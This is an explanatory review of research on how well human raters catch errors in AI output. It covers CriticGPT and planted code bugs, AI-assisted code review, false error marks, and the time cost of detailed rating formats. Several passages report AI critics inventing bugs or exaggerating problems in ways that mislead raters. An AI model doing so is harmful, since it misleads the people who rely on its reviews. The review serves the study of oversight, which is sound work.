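The first reason suggests that some of the gap comes from how reviewers approach the task. A contractor who describes one real fault well and then stops has written a useful critique but may have missed the planted bug. In the study, the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, so asking people for several possible faults might help, though it would also encourage weak objections. The researchers didn't test this, and they had no group that gave only a score.

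The study roughly compared AI models that give verdicts with models that write critiques. The researchers trained some models only to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, models that wrote critiques still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The two kinds of model were trained differently, so the format may not explain the difference in results, and people may not show the same pattern.

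### Reviewing with CriticGPT's comments

In another condition, the contractors' form already contained CriticGPT's critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Contractors wrote much more comprehensive critiques with help from a GPT‑4-based critic model. On natural bugs, scorers preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time. That figure measures preference, not how many more bugs the contractors caught, although OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) presented it as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time.

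Most of the improvement probably came from the model. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and scorers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted human ones about as often as they preferred the assisted critiques (63% for CriticGPT). Because the form came already filled in, a contractor could have submitted a comprehensive critique without changing anything or noticing any bugs. In the 2022 summary experiment, by contrast, raters had to choose which AI critiques to copy into their lists.

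The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised quibbles less often than ChatGPT, but both did so much more often than unaided people. Contractors working with CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than unaided people.

Reviewers need to select CriticGPT's comments carefully, because some can be unnecessary or exaggerated. In one example, a user asked for a function that would open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have allowed files in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT found this security hole. But it also objected that the function could only read files, which was all the code needed to do, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it exaggerated some of the other problems.

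CriticGPT can find more bugs by writing longer critiques, but these also contain more false or trivial objections. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating many critiques of each answer and choosing one using a score that combined predicted quality with a bonus for length. A larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious comments. No bonus setting let the models match contractors working with CriticGPT, who made fewer spurious comments at the same level of comprehensiveness. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

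### Answers first rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

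The 24% and 6% describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to catch an error. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had named a problem, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless that were not selected this way.

Suppose there are 1,000 such answers and CriticGPT flags a problem in 250 of them. If contractors downgrade 24% of those, they downgrade 60 answers, or 6% of the 1,000. Unaided contractors who reread all 1,000 would also downgrade 60, possibly the same ones. In that case, CriticGPT would have saved work by narrowing down which answers to recheck, but its critiques wouldn't have helped contractors find more problems. If it had flagged a problem in every answer, the comparison would be fair, and the critiques would have made a large difference. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers it flagged.

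A fair test would randomly show contractors either a flagged answer alone or the answer with its critique. Someone would also need to check the disputed problems independently, because even a mistaken critique can lower a rating if it is persuasive.

The experiment lacked a fair comparison, but it still found hundreds of answers with problems that the first rater had missed or thought unimportant. Developers can use a critic to find answers worth rechecking, even if the critic doesn't help people judge them.

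### Choosing the correct program in 20 minutes

Another experiment tested whether AI critiques helped contractors identify correct code. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt hard programming-competition problems many times each, then paired a solution that passed the problem's tests with one that failed. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some saw an AI critique of each solution.

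Contractors with critiques were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, with or without critiques.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they generated only one critique of each solution, using an early version of the critic that lacked the search for better critiques. Reading objections to both programs may also not help much if some of them are invented and the reader can't run anything to check.

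This experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF than the 50-minute reviews, because contractors chose between two answers and the tests determined which was correct. The problems, the critic and the contractors' tools all differed from those in the earlier experiments, so we can't conclude that time pressure made the critiques useless. But the result does show that a critic that is good at finding planted bugs won't necessarily help people choose between two programs. Saunders and colleagues had also found little benefit from AI critiques when people chose between answers.

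### Professional reviewers with a GPT-4 review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help with code review more directly. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 people, nearly all of them working developers. Some reviewers started with nothing, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase them, but told reviewers that they were automatically generated.

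| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total minutes, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Total minutes, median | 37 | 42 | 50 |

GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average, so reviewers who started with those reviews added few of the problems GPT-4 had missed. If people found half the problems on their own and GPT-4 independently found 42%, a combined list would contain about 71%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and models tend to find the same easy problems, but reviewers should still have found more with GPT-4's help than without it.

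Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to where people looked. Reviewers who were given a GPT-4 review mostly commented on the places it had already mentioned. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers. The researchers therefore recommend showing people AI reviews only after they have done their own.

Two earlier experiments they describe also show that reviewers' attention shifts easily. In one, with 106 people, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In the other, with 85 people, existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

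The additional problems that GPT-4 raised were mostly less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving an average of 2.2 to the planted problems, 1.8 to other problems that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 to other problems that GPT-4 found. GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already easy to follow, but missed a serious bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

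The study was small, and its result for detection is imprecise. If unaided reviewers find 50% of the problems, reviewers with GPT-4's help could plausibly find anywhere from about 33% to 66%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Most of the planted problems were maintenance issues, such as duplicated code, rather than bugs that would make a program give wrong results. The experiment gives no sign that AI reviews saved time, though the differences in time weren't statistically significant.

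The complete reviews show what a better critic might achieve. Reviewers kept nearly every planted problem in them, so they didn't reject good suggestions out of distrust. But those reviews listed no false problems, so they don't show whether reviewers would reject bad suggestions. People kept 89% of the points in GPT-4's reviews, and the experiment doesn't show how many they should have rejected.

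### AI-assisted code review in 2025 and 2026

Models have become far better at programming since GPT-4, so a current AI critic would almost certainly find more bugs. Research on the people who use these critics has advanced less. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still cited the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. The newer trials below measure acceptance, agreement or time, and none compares how many known bugs similar reviewers find with and without a current AI critic.

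*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether developers reject bad suggestions. The 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as written by an AI or a person had no clear effect, so a warning label may not make reviewers more careful.

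Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people AI recommendations to accept or reject real code changes. People saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with both comments and explanations attached to the relevant code. They trusted the version with full explanations most, but agreed with the AI most often (89%) when they saw comments without explanations. Full explanations may have led people to question the AI more. To show that explanations improved people's decisions, the researchers would also need to measure whether people disagreed in the right cases.

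AI assistance can lengthen or shorten code reviews, depending on what the reviewer has to read. In a randomized trial at Meta (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025), reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written fixes based on their comments, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI review assistant with more than 200 engineers and found that it shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions as 23% per code change and 40% per line. Reviews may have been shorter because the assistant found problems quickly or because people stopped looking sooner.

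Developers are more selective in everyday work than the 89% in Tufano's experiment might suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI reviewers suggested, a much lower rate than for human suggestions. The 89% and 16.6% aren't directly comparable, because keeping a comment in a review takes less commitment than changing the code. Developers may also reject suggestions that are correct but not worth the effort.

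Reviewers increasingly have to check whole programs written by AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising such agents on tasks with hidden defects, including a mistake in how a program handled refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not reveal that mistake. Some people didn't get a defect fixed even after seeing evidence of it. As with the bleach reply, people can miss an error at several stages, and a critique that points it out helps at only some of them.

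Reviewers also seem to be paying less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline, but developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted programming had made reviewing more of a burden, partly because there were more changes and they were larger. OpenAI's contractors missed many planted bugs even with about 50 minutes to review a short piece of code, so reviewers with less time for each line will probably miss more.

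## Whether the extra errors are real and change the verdict

Detailed forms and AI critiques give developers a longer list of reported errors. Some may not exist, and others may be real but too small to affect anyone's judgment of the answer. In either case, the developer pays for detail that doesn't improve the ratings.

### False marks on hotel highlights

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood asked 124 crowd workers to mark errors in AI-written "highlights", single sentences that advertise a hotel. Workers compared each highlight with the hotel's description and marked words that contradicted it, took it out of context or added something it didn't mention.

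The researchers sensibly ran three pilot studies, chose native English speakers with good records on the platform, and paid a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check was a highlight that listed views across the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed.

Experts at the company then inspected 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, and found no actual error in 32 of them. That is a precision of about 47%, but precision across all marks could differ because some types of error were more common than others.

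False marks were a bigger problem with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Haste usually makes raters miss errors, but when they check a text against a source, it can also make them report errors that aren't there.

An earlier set of judgments is weak evidence that marking is harder to do properly than classifying a whole text. Thirty people had put each of 120 highlights into one of four categories, such as "no errors" or "contradiction". The researchers dropped everyone who failed a single attention check, which left 19 to 22 judgments per highlight, so about two-thirds of people had passed. If the same share passed each of two independent checks, 44% would pass both, well above 24%. But the comparison is very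 rough because the workers and the checks were different.

### A manual check of 108 marks

Kasner and colleagues chose their crowd workers more carefully, requiring them to pass a qualification task. The workers marked errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, each shown beside the underlying data. The researchers then checked 108 of the marks by hand.

| Researchers' verdict on the mark | Number | Share |
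|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

Precision is 45% if only fully correct marks count, and 65% if partly correct and wrongly categorised marks are included. The higher figure makes more sense for judging whether people catch errors, because a rater who labels a contradiction as "incoherent" has still found a problem.

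Both figures are approximate. Seven of the researchers divided the work, and only one judged each mark, though they discussed unclear cases. When they checked marks made by AI models, they took equal numbers from each error category. If they did the same here, rare and confusing categories make up more of the table than they would of everyday use.

A reviewer of the paper asked whether a task with such low accuracy was worth doing. Kasner and colleagues replied that the detail makes up for the extra noise, because marks explain a judgment and other people can use them. That reply is fair if somebody checks the marks, but a developer who only adds them up will also count the false ones.

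Neither study shows that marking causes false alarms, because neither had a comparable group that gave only overall scores. Raters who give overall scores may also take points off for errors that aren't there, but a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show why they took the points off. Marking may therefore make visible some false alarms that also affect overall scores.

### Seeing more errors or objecting more readily

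Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity, which is a person's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, and the reporting threshold, which is how suspicious the person has to be before objecting. An instruction to find errors could improve sensitivity by making people read more carefully. It could also just lower the threshold, so that they report doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

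Take the earlier example of a rater with 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and suppose the rater privately feels the following about them.

| Rater's suspicion | Wrong answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 6 |
| Slight | 5 | 14 |
| None | 6 | 60 |

When the rater flags only the strong suspicions, the rates are the same as before, 45% detection and 7.5% false alarms. Now the rater gets a new form with instructions to list every possible error, and flags the slight suspicions too. Detection rises to 70%, even though the rater hasn't noticed anything new. False alarms also rise, to 25%, and precision falls from 60% to 41%. If the form had made the rater more perceptive, detection could have risen without the extra false alarms.

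Researchers can measure sensitivity separately by asking people to rate how suspicious they are of each answer. They then calculate the area under the curve, which is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every wrong answer as more suspicious than every correct one. For the rater above, it is about 0.76 regardless of which suspicions the rater reports.

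By this standard, the AI assistant that helped law students review debt cases probably improved their judgment, since they caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms. No experiment described here has measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for similar raters with and without error marking.

Research on fake news shows how easily a lower threshold can be mistaken for better perception. In an online game called Bad News, players learn common tricks of misinformation by using them. Early studies found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis that separated sensitivity from threshold. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, and were no better at telling true from fake.

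One exception, a large study in India, used different headlines before and after the game, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar study with 150 Indian participants but varied which set came first. They found no significant change in sensitivity or threshold. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports another experiment in which the game made people more suspicious but had little if any effect on sensitivity, and adds that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale. Judging headlines is a different task from marking errors, but telling raters to look for errors could easily have the same effect.

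A form can also raise the threshold for objecting by making each objection more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong value, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The people who had to supply values may have noticed errors and let them pass to avoid the work, or looked less carefully. Either would be a problem for written critiques, which take more work per error than highlights.

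Participants' attitudes mattered more than the other factors Beck and colleagues examined. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

### Whether a second person removes false marks

False alarms matter less if someone else reviews the marks and deletes the wrong ones. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding fake marks to translations that professional translators were about to review. They placed each fake mark on one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked, and labelled it as a major error of a randomly chosen type.

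The translators who served as raters kept 13% of the fake marks in the Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in the English-to-German texts. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. A few raters accounted for many of the kept marks, including one who kept 79%. The typical rater kept 9% or 14%, depending on the language pair.

So a second pass removes most random false marks, but these should be easier to reject than an honest rater's mistakes, which usually have some reason behind them. A second pass is probably less likely to remove a plausible false alarm, such as an invented bug in an AI critique of code.

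### Real errors that make no difference

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, AI critiques lowered people's ratings of summaries but did little to help them choose between two answers. To see how both can happen, suppose a rater would give the bleach reply 3 out of 5 and a competing reply 4. Finding another error in the bleach reply lowers its score but doesn't change which reply the rater prefers. The preference reverses only if the rater finds an error in the competing reply and takes off more than a point for it.

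The hotel study gives some idea of how many reported errors are serious, because Schmidtová and colleagues estimated how guests would react to the problem behind each of the 60 marks.

| Likely effect | Marks |
|---|---|
| None, because there was no error | 32 |
| Guests unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Guests might complain | 13 |
| Guests likely to want compensation, or serious harm to the company's reputation | 2 |

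Only a quarter of the marks identified something a guest might complain about. If raters gave the other marks the same weight, the scores would mostly reflect trivial or imaginary faults. A rater who reports a small error and still gives a high score may be judging well. The verdict should change when the error is serious, so a fair way to test this would be to plant errors of known severity and check whether the worst ones change raters' verdicts.

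### Experts who rejected wrong scores but kept their own

*EduPanel* comes closer to testing whether people act on what they find, although the errors were in an AI's judgments, not in the material being judged. Its AI scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points from the original, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use.

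The experts rejected 44% of the planted scores overall. They rejected 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Their area under the curve was 0.77, so they distinguished good advice from bad about as well as the imaginary rater above.

But they rarely revised their own ratings. They changed 21% of them after seeing a planted score and 17% after seeing a sound one. *EduPanel* concludes that detecting a planted score does not necessarily lead raters to revise their own.

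The low revision rate is less worrying than it sounds, because the experts had already scored each video before they saw the AI's opinion. If they then decided that the AI was wrong, they had no reason to change their own score. Revising so rarely also limited the effect of AI errors they didn't catch. Only 17% of the ratings they revised after seeing a planted score moved towards it, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

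The AI's sound advice seemed to improve the experts' verdicts a little. On items without planted errors, their scores were off by an average of 0.87 points before they saw the AI's scores and 0.73 afterwards. However, the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments. When the scores were instead compared with various averages of the experts' unaided scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without help, so some of the gain may have come from scoring the videos twice.

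The study therefore doesn't show that raters ignore errors they find. It gives some support to asking raters for a verdict before showing them AI advice, which Tufano and colleagues also recommended for code review. But people may then stick to a first verdict that was wrong. All 12 experts had accepted a video's explanation that put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI caught the mistake.

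### How far wrong advice misleads people

Committing to an answer first doesn't always protect people from misleading AI advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) re-analysed public data from experiments in which people answered, saw AI advice and then answered again. Misleading advice made answers worse both for non-experts on an art task and for professionals on a task about skin conditions. In the art task, people who resisted bad advice better also tended to do worse when the advice was good, as would happen if they were less willing to accept any advice. To do well in both situations, people have to recognise which advice is wrong.

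Expertise only partly protects raters from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

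### Showing evidence for and against

Changing how the AI presents its advice may work better than telling people to be careful. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied people reporting illegal posts on social media. European law requires platforms to let users report these posts, and users have to say why a post is illegal. The 450 participants, all in Germany, looked through a simulated feed with two illegal posts and chose the legal provision each one violated.

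A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, as in a conventional AI explanation. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone who had help received correct advice on one of the illegal posts and wrong advice on the other. For those who saw arguments on both sides, wrong advice meant that the arguments favoured the wrong provision.

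| AI advice | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% chose correctly | 82.0% chose correctly |
| Wrong | 46.0% chose correctly | 74.0% chose correctly |

Seeing both sides helped a lot when the AI was wrong. The small disadvantage when it was right could be due to chance. Even if that disadvantage is real, on these figures showing both sides gives more correct answers overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

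People were more likely to follow the AI to a wrong provision if it was closely related to the right one, such as the provision on inciting crimes when the post was hate speech, than if it was unrelated. AI critiques probably carry the same risk, since a nearly correct objection is harder to dismiss than an absurd one.

The arguments may not explain the whole improvement. The single suggestion was already highlighted on the form, and removing the highlight alone might have helped. Many of the other provisions had only brief or placeholder arguments, so people may have narrowed their choice by noticing which ones had more text. The two illegal posts were also versions of the same case, so good advice on the first could have helped with the second.

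Choosing the right provision more often didn't improve the rest of the report. Sekwenz and colleagues had two people grade the reasons that participants wrote, and neither kind of help improved the grades. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that people who saw both sides responded more proportionately.

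The result was less encouraging in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, where one group of raters saw two opposing AI arguments about each sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The arguments didn't mislead raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, but they didn't help on sentences it had judged correctly either. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments.

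Other groups in *Human-AI Complementarity* saw only one side or only the evidence. The quotations had helped more than the verdict, and splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, but they lost that gain when it was wrong. Raters who saw search results with selected quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who haven't seen that conclusion can't copy it.

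Pointing people to evidence isn't always safe, though. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights helped them confirm correct answers, but the researchers link this highlighting to the way misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers.

Most of these experiments used wrong answers or wrong labels. A misleading critique is slightly different because it describes a fault that isn't there. The closest match is probably the planted scores in *EduPanel* that were too harsh. The experts rejected 40% of those and 51% of the scores that were too generous. There were only 17 harsh scores and nine generous ones, so the gap may be due to chance, but it's no reason to think people spot unfair criticism more easily than unearned praise.

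## What each format costs in time

If a detailed form takes twice as long to fill in, a developer could instead pay two people to give quick verdicts on the same answer. The form is worth the extra time only if one rater using it catches more errors than those two people would between them. Two studies timed detailed forms against simple verdicts, and the forms took 9% longer in one study and 92% longer in the other.

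### Whole answers and separate sentences

In the medical study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took an average of 239.3 seconds to judge an answer as a whole and 459.8 seconds to judge up to six of its sentences separately. At the study's pay of $25 an hour, that is about $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. Judging sentences required up to 18 ratings (three per sentence), compared with three for the whole answer, but took less than twice as long, presumably because some of the work, such as reading the patient's question, was the same in both formats.

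The researchers recommend reducing rating time by having physicians rate only three sentences. To test this, they drew random sets of three from their existing ratings. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six, and the researchers estimated that rating three sentences would take about as long as giving the whole answer one rating. The actual time saved may be smaller, since physicians would still have to read the other sentences for context.

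Checking a random sample of an answer's sentences works for comparing models but is a poor way to catch errors, because nobody checks the sentences left out. If an eight-sentence answer contains one false sentence, a random sample of three includes it only 37.5% of the time, and a sample of six includes it 75%.

### Marking passages while choosing between answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller time burden. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. A small Llama model, given the source document, then wrote two long answers to each question. In a pilot, three people highlighted what they liked and disliked and explained why. The researchers turned these explanations into a list of 39 reasons.

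In the main task, four new raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons for each highlight, and chose the better answer with a brief explanation. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone, after the researchers removed outliers such as long breaks. The researchers think the difference was small because choosing already required raters to read a demanding question and two long answers carefully and judge the answers.

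The number of marks supports that explanation. Raters made about ten highlights per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which nobody could do in 36 seconds, so marking must have replaced some of the thinking they would otherwise have done before choosing. Short answers take less time to read, so marking them would probably increase the total time by a larger proportion.

The four raters, who all marked the same 100 items, agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact highlights and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because they hadn't asked raters to mark every good and bad passage and they expect that raters would have endorsed many of one another's marks if asked. That is plausible, but it means the extra 36 seconds didn't cover a thorough search. Raters could also dislike a passage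 for reasons other than an error. The study shows that marking can add little time, but not that it helps people catch more errors.

Incomplete marks can still be useful for training. The researchers had the Llama model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a new training pair in which the later version was preferred, so one marked pair of answers could supply about ten training pairs instead of one. When people compared answers, a model trained on these rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, while one trained on ordinary choices had 1465.

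Software can also do some of the detailed work before the rater starts. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a program that splits two answers into single claims and links similar ones. In a study with 160 crowd workers, accuracy rose by 4.7% and each comparison took 18 seconds longer. Accuracy meant matching the choices people had made in an existing dataset, and those people may have missed errors themselves.

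### Error Span Annotation

Translation researchers have timed two ways of marking errors, Error Span Annotation and MQM. In MQM, raters also choose a category for each error.

Kocmi and colleagues averaged the raters' median times per segment and got 34 seconds for Error Span Annotation and 49 seconds for MQM. When they pooled all the raters, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds. They used medians because some raters had taken breaks of several hours. The MQM raters also earned twice as much per hour, so based on the averaged medians, MQM cost nearly three times as much per segment.

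Both groups marked errors, so these times don't show how much time marking adds to overall scoring. Kocmi and colleagues compared their results with overall scores from an earlier evaluation, but they had no timing data for those scores. They say overall scoring is much faster than MQM, based on anecdote and intuition.

### Starting from an AI's marks

Raters using Error Span Annotation spend much of their time looking for errors, so Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had a GPT-4 system highlight possible errors first (*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 2024). Professional translators then edited the marks and gave the score themselves. The system tended to mark too much, which the researchers preferred to marking too little because deleting a false mark is faster than finding a missed error.

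With AI assistance, the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. (The 58 seconds seems to describe the same unassisted ratings as the 34 seconds above, but it is probably a mean, which a few long pauses can raise.) The researchers also calculate that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. But the AI had supplied most of the marks. The average number of marks per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63, and nobody checked how many of the additional ones were real errors.

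The researchers reused Kocmi and colleagues' random-word test to check whether raters had stopped looking for errors on their own, and left the damaged words unmarked. One altered sentence read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never."

| Result for planted errors | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rater highlighted the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got a lower score | 86% | 76% |

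Raters with AI marks highlighted more of the damage, so they weren't simply accepting what the AI had marked. But they were less likely to score the damaged version below the original, possibly because the AI's marks had already lowered the original's score. Originals averaged 75.8 with the marks and 79.5 without them, while damaged versions averaged 52.6 in both groups. The groups were different people, which could also explain either result. And random words are easy to spot, so raters who noticed them might still have missed a subtle mistranslation that the AI hadn't marked.

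The AI marked no errors in about 24% of segments, and raters added nothing to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues suggest skipping such segments, which would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. But it would miss the errors that raters found in the other 12%, or about three of every 100 segments overall.

### How many errors the same time could catch

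Suppose a rater who gives an overall judgment catches 30% of errors. Two raters working independently both miss a given error 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch 51%. To be better than adding a second rater, a format that takes twice as long has to help one rater catch more than 51%. If it takes *t* times as long, the rater has to catch more than 1 − 0.7<sup>*t*</sup>. Values of *t* between 1 and 2 make sense because a developer can get a second judgment on only some of the answers.

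For the medical study's time ratio of 1.92, the threshold is about 50%, so judging separate sentences would need to raise the detection rate by two-thirds. For the ratio of 1.09 in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the threshold is about 32%, so marking would need to raise the rate only slightly.

Real raters are not fully independent, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. One rater still catches 30% on average, but two catch 75% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 47% overall.

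In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) gathered 13 sets of results from software testing, document reviews and usability inspections. On average, one person found 30% of the known problems and two people found 44%. If people had worked independently with the same individual detection rates, pairs would have averaged about 48%. The second person typically increased the number of problems found by about half, with a range of 25% to 78%.

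| Detailed format | Time compared with an overall judgment | Threshold if raters are independent | Threshold if a second rater adds half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any format that takes twice as long | 2.00 | 51% | 45% |
| Separate sentences, medical answers | 1.92 | 50% | 44% |
| Marks plus a choice, long answers | 1.09 | 32% | 31% |

The more often raters overlook the same errors, the stronger the case for a detailed format. If everyone who gives an overall judgment misses the same 70% of errors, two overall judgments still catch only 30%. A detailed format that takes twice as long as one overall judgment is then a better use of the time if it catches more than 30%.

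Adding a second rater also adds false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and each rater flags 30% of the wrong answers and 7.5% of the sound ones. One rater catches six wrong answers and raises six false alarms. If the developer counts an answer as flagged when either rater objects, two independent raters together catch about ten wrong answers and raise about 12 false alarms. A detailed format that fell slightly short of the threshold could still be better if it raised fewer false alarms. The calculation also favours overall judgments because it assumes that the developer acts on every objection instead of averaging the two scores.

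By the same method, MQM catches more errors than Error Span Annotation in the same amount of time, but probably fewer for the same money. MQM raters highlighted 76% of the planted errors and Error Span Annotation raters highlighted 56%. MQM took 1.44 times as long, and using that extra time for more Error Span Annotation would raise its figure to about 69%. But MQM raters also earned twice as much, so the money for one MQM rating would pay for almost three Error Span Annotation ratings, which would catch about 91% of the errors if the raters were independent. If raters tended to miss the same errors, that figure would be lower, though probably not below 76%.

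### Experiments that changed the time limit

Mäntylä and Itkonen also ran their own experiment, in which 130 students tested a text editor containing planted and natural defects. One group had two hours, while the other had no time limit and spent an average of 9.9 hours. The researchers then combined the reports of randomly chosen students to see what those students would have found together.

| Measure | One tester, two hours | One tester, no limit | Five testers, two hours each |
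|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Different defects found | 7.6 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| Precision, counting each real defect once | 82% | 73% | 69% |

Each person found about a third fewer defects under the time limit, but five people working under it together found 71% more than one person working without it for the same total time. Somebody would still have to merge the five lists and remove the false reports.

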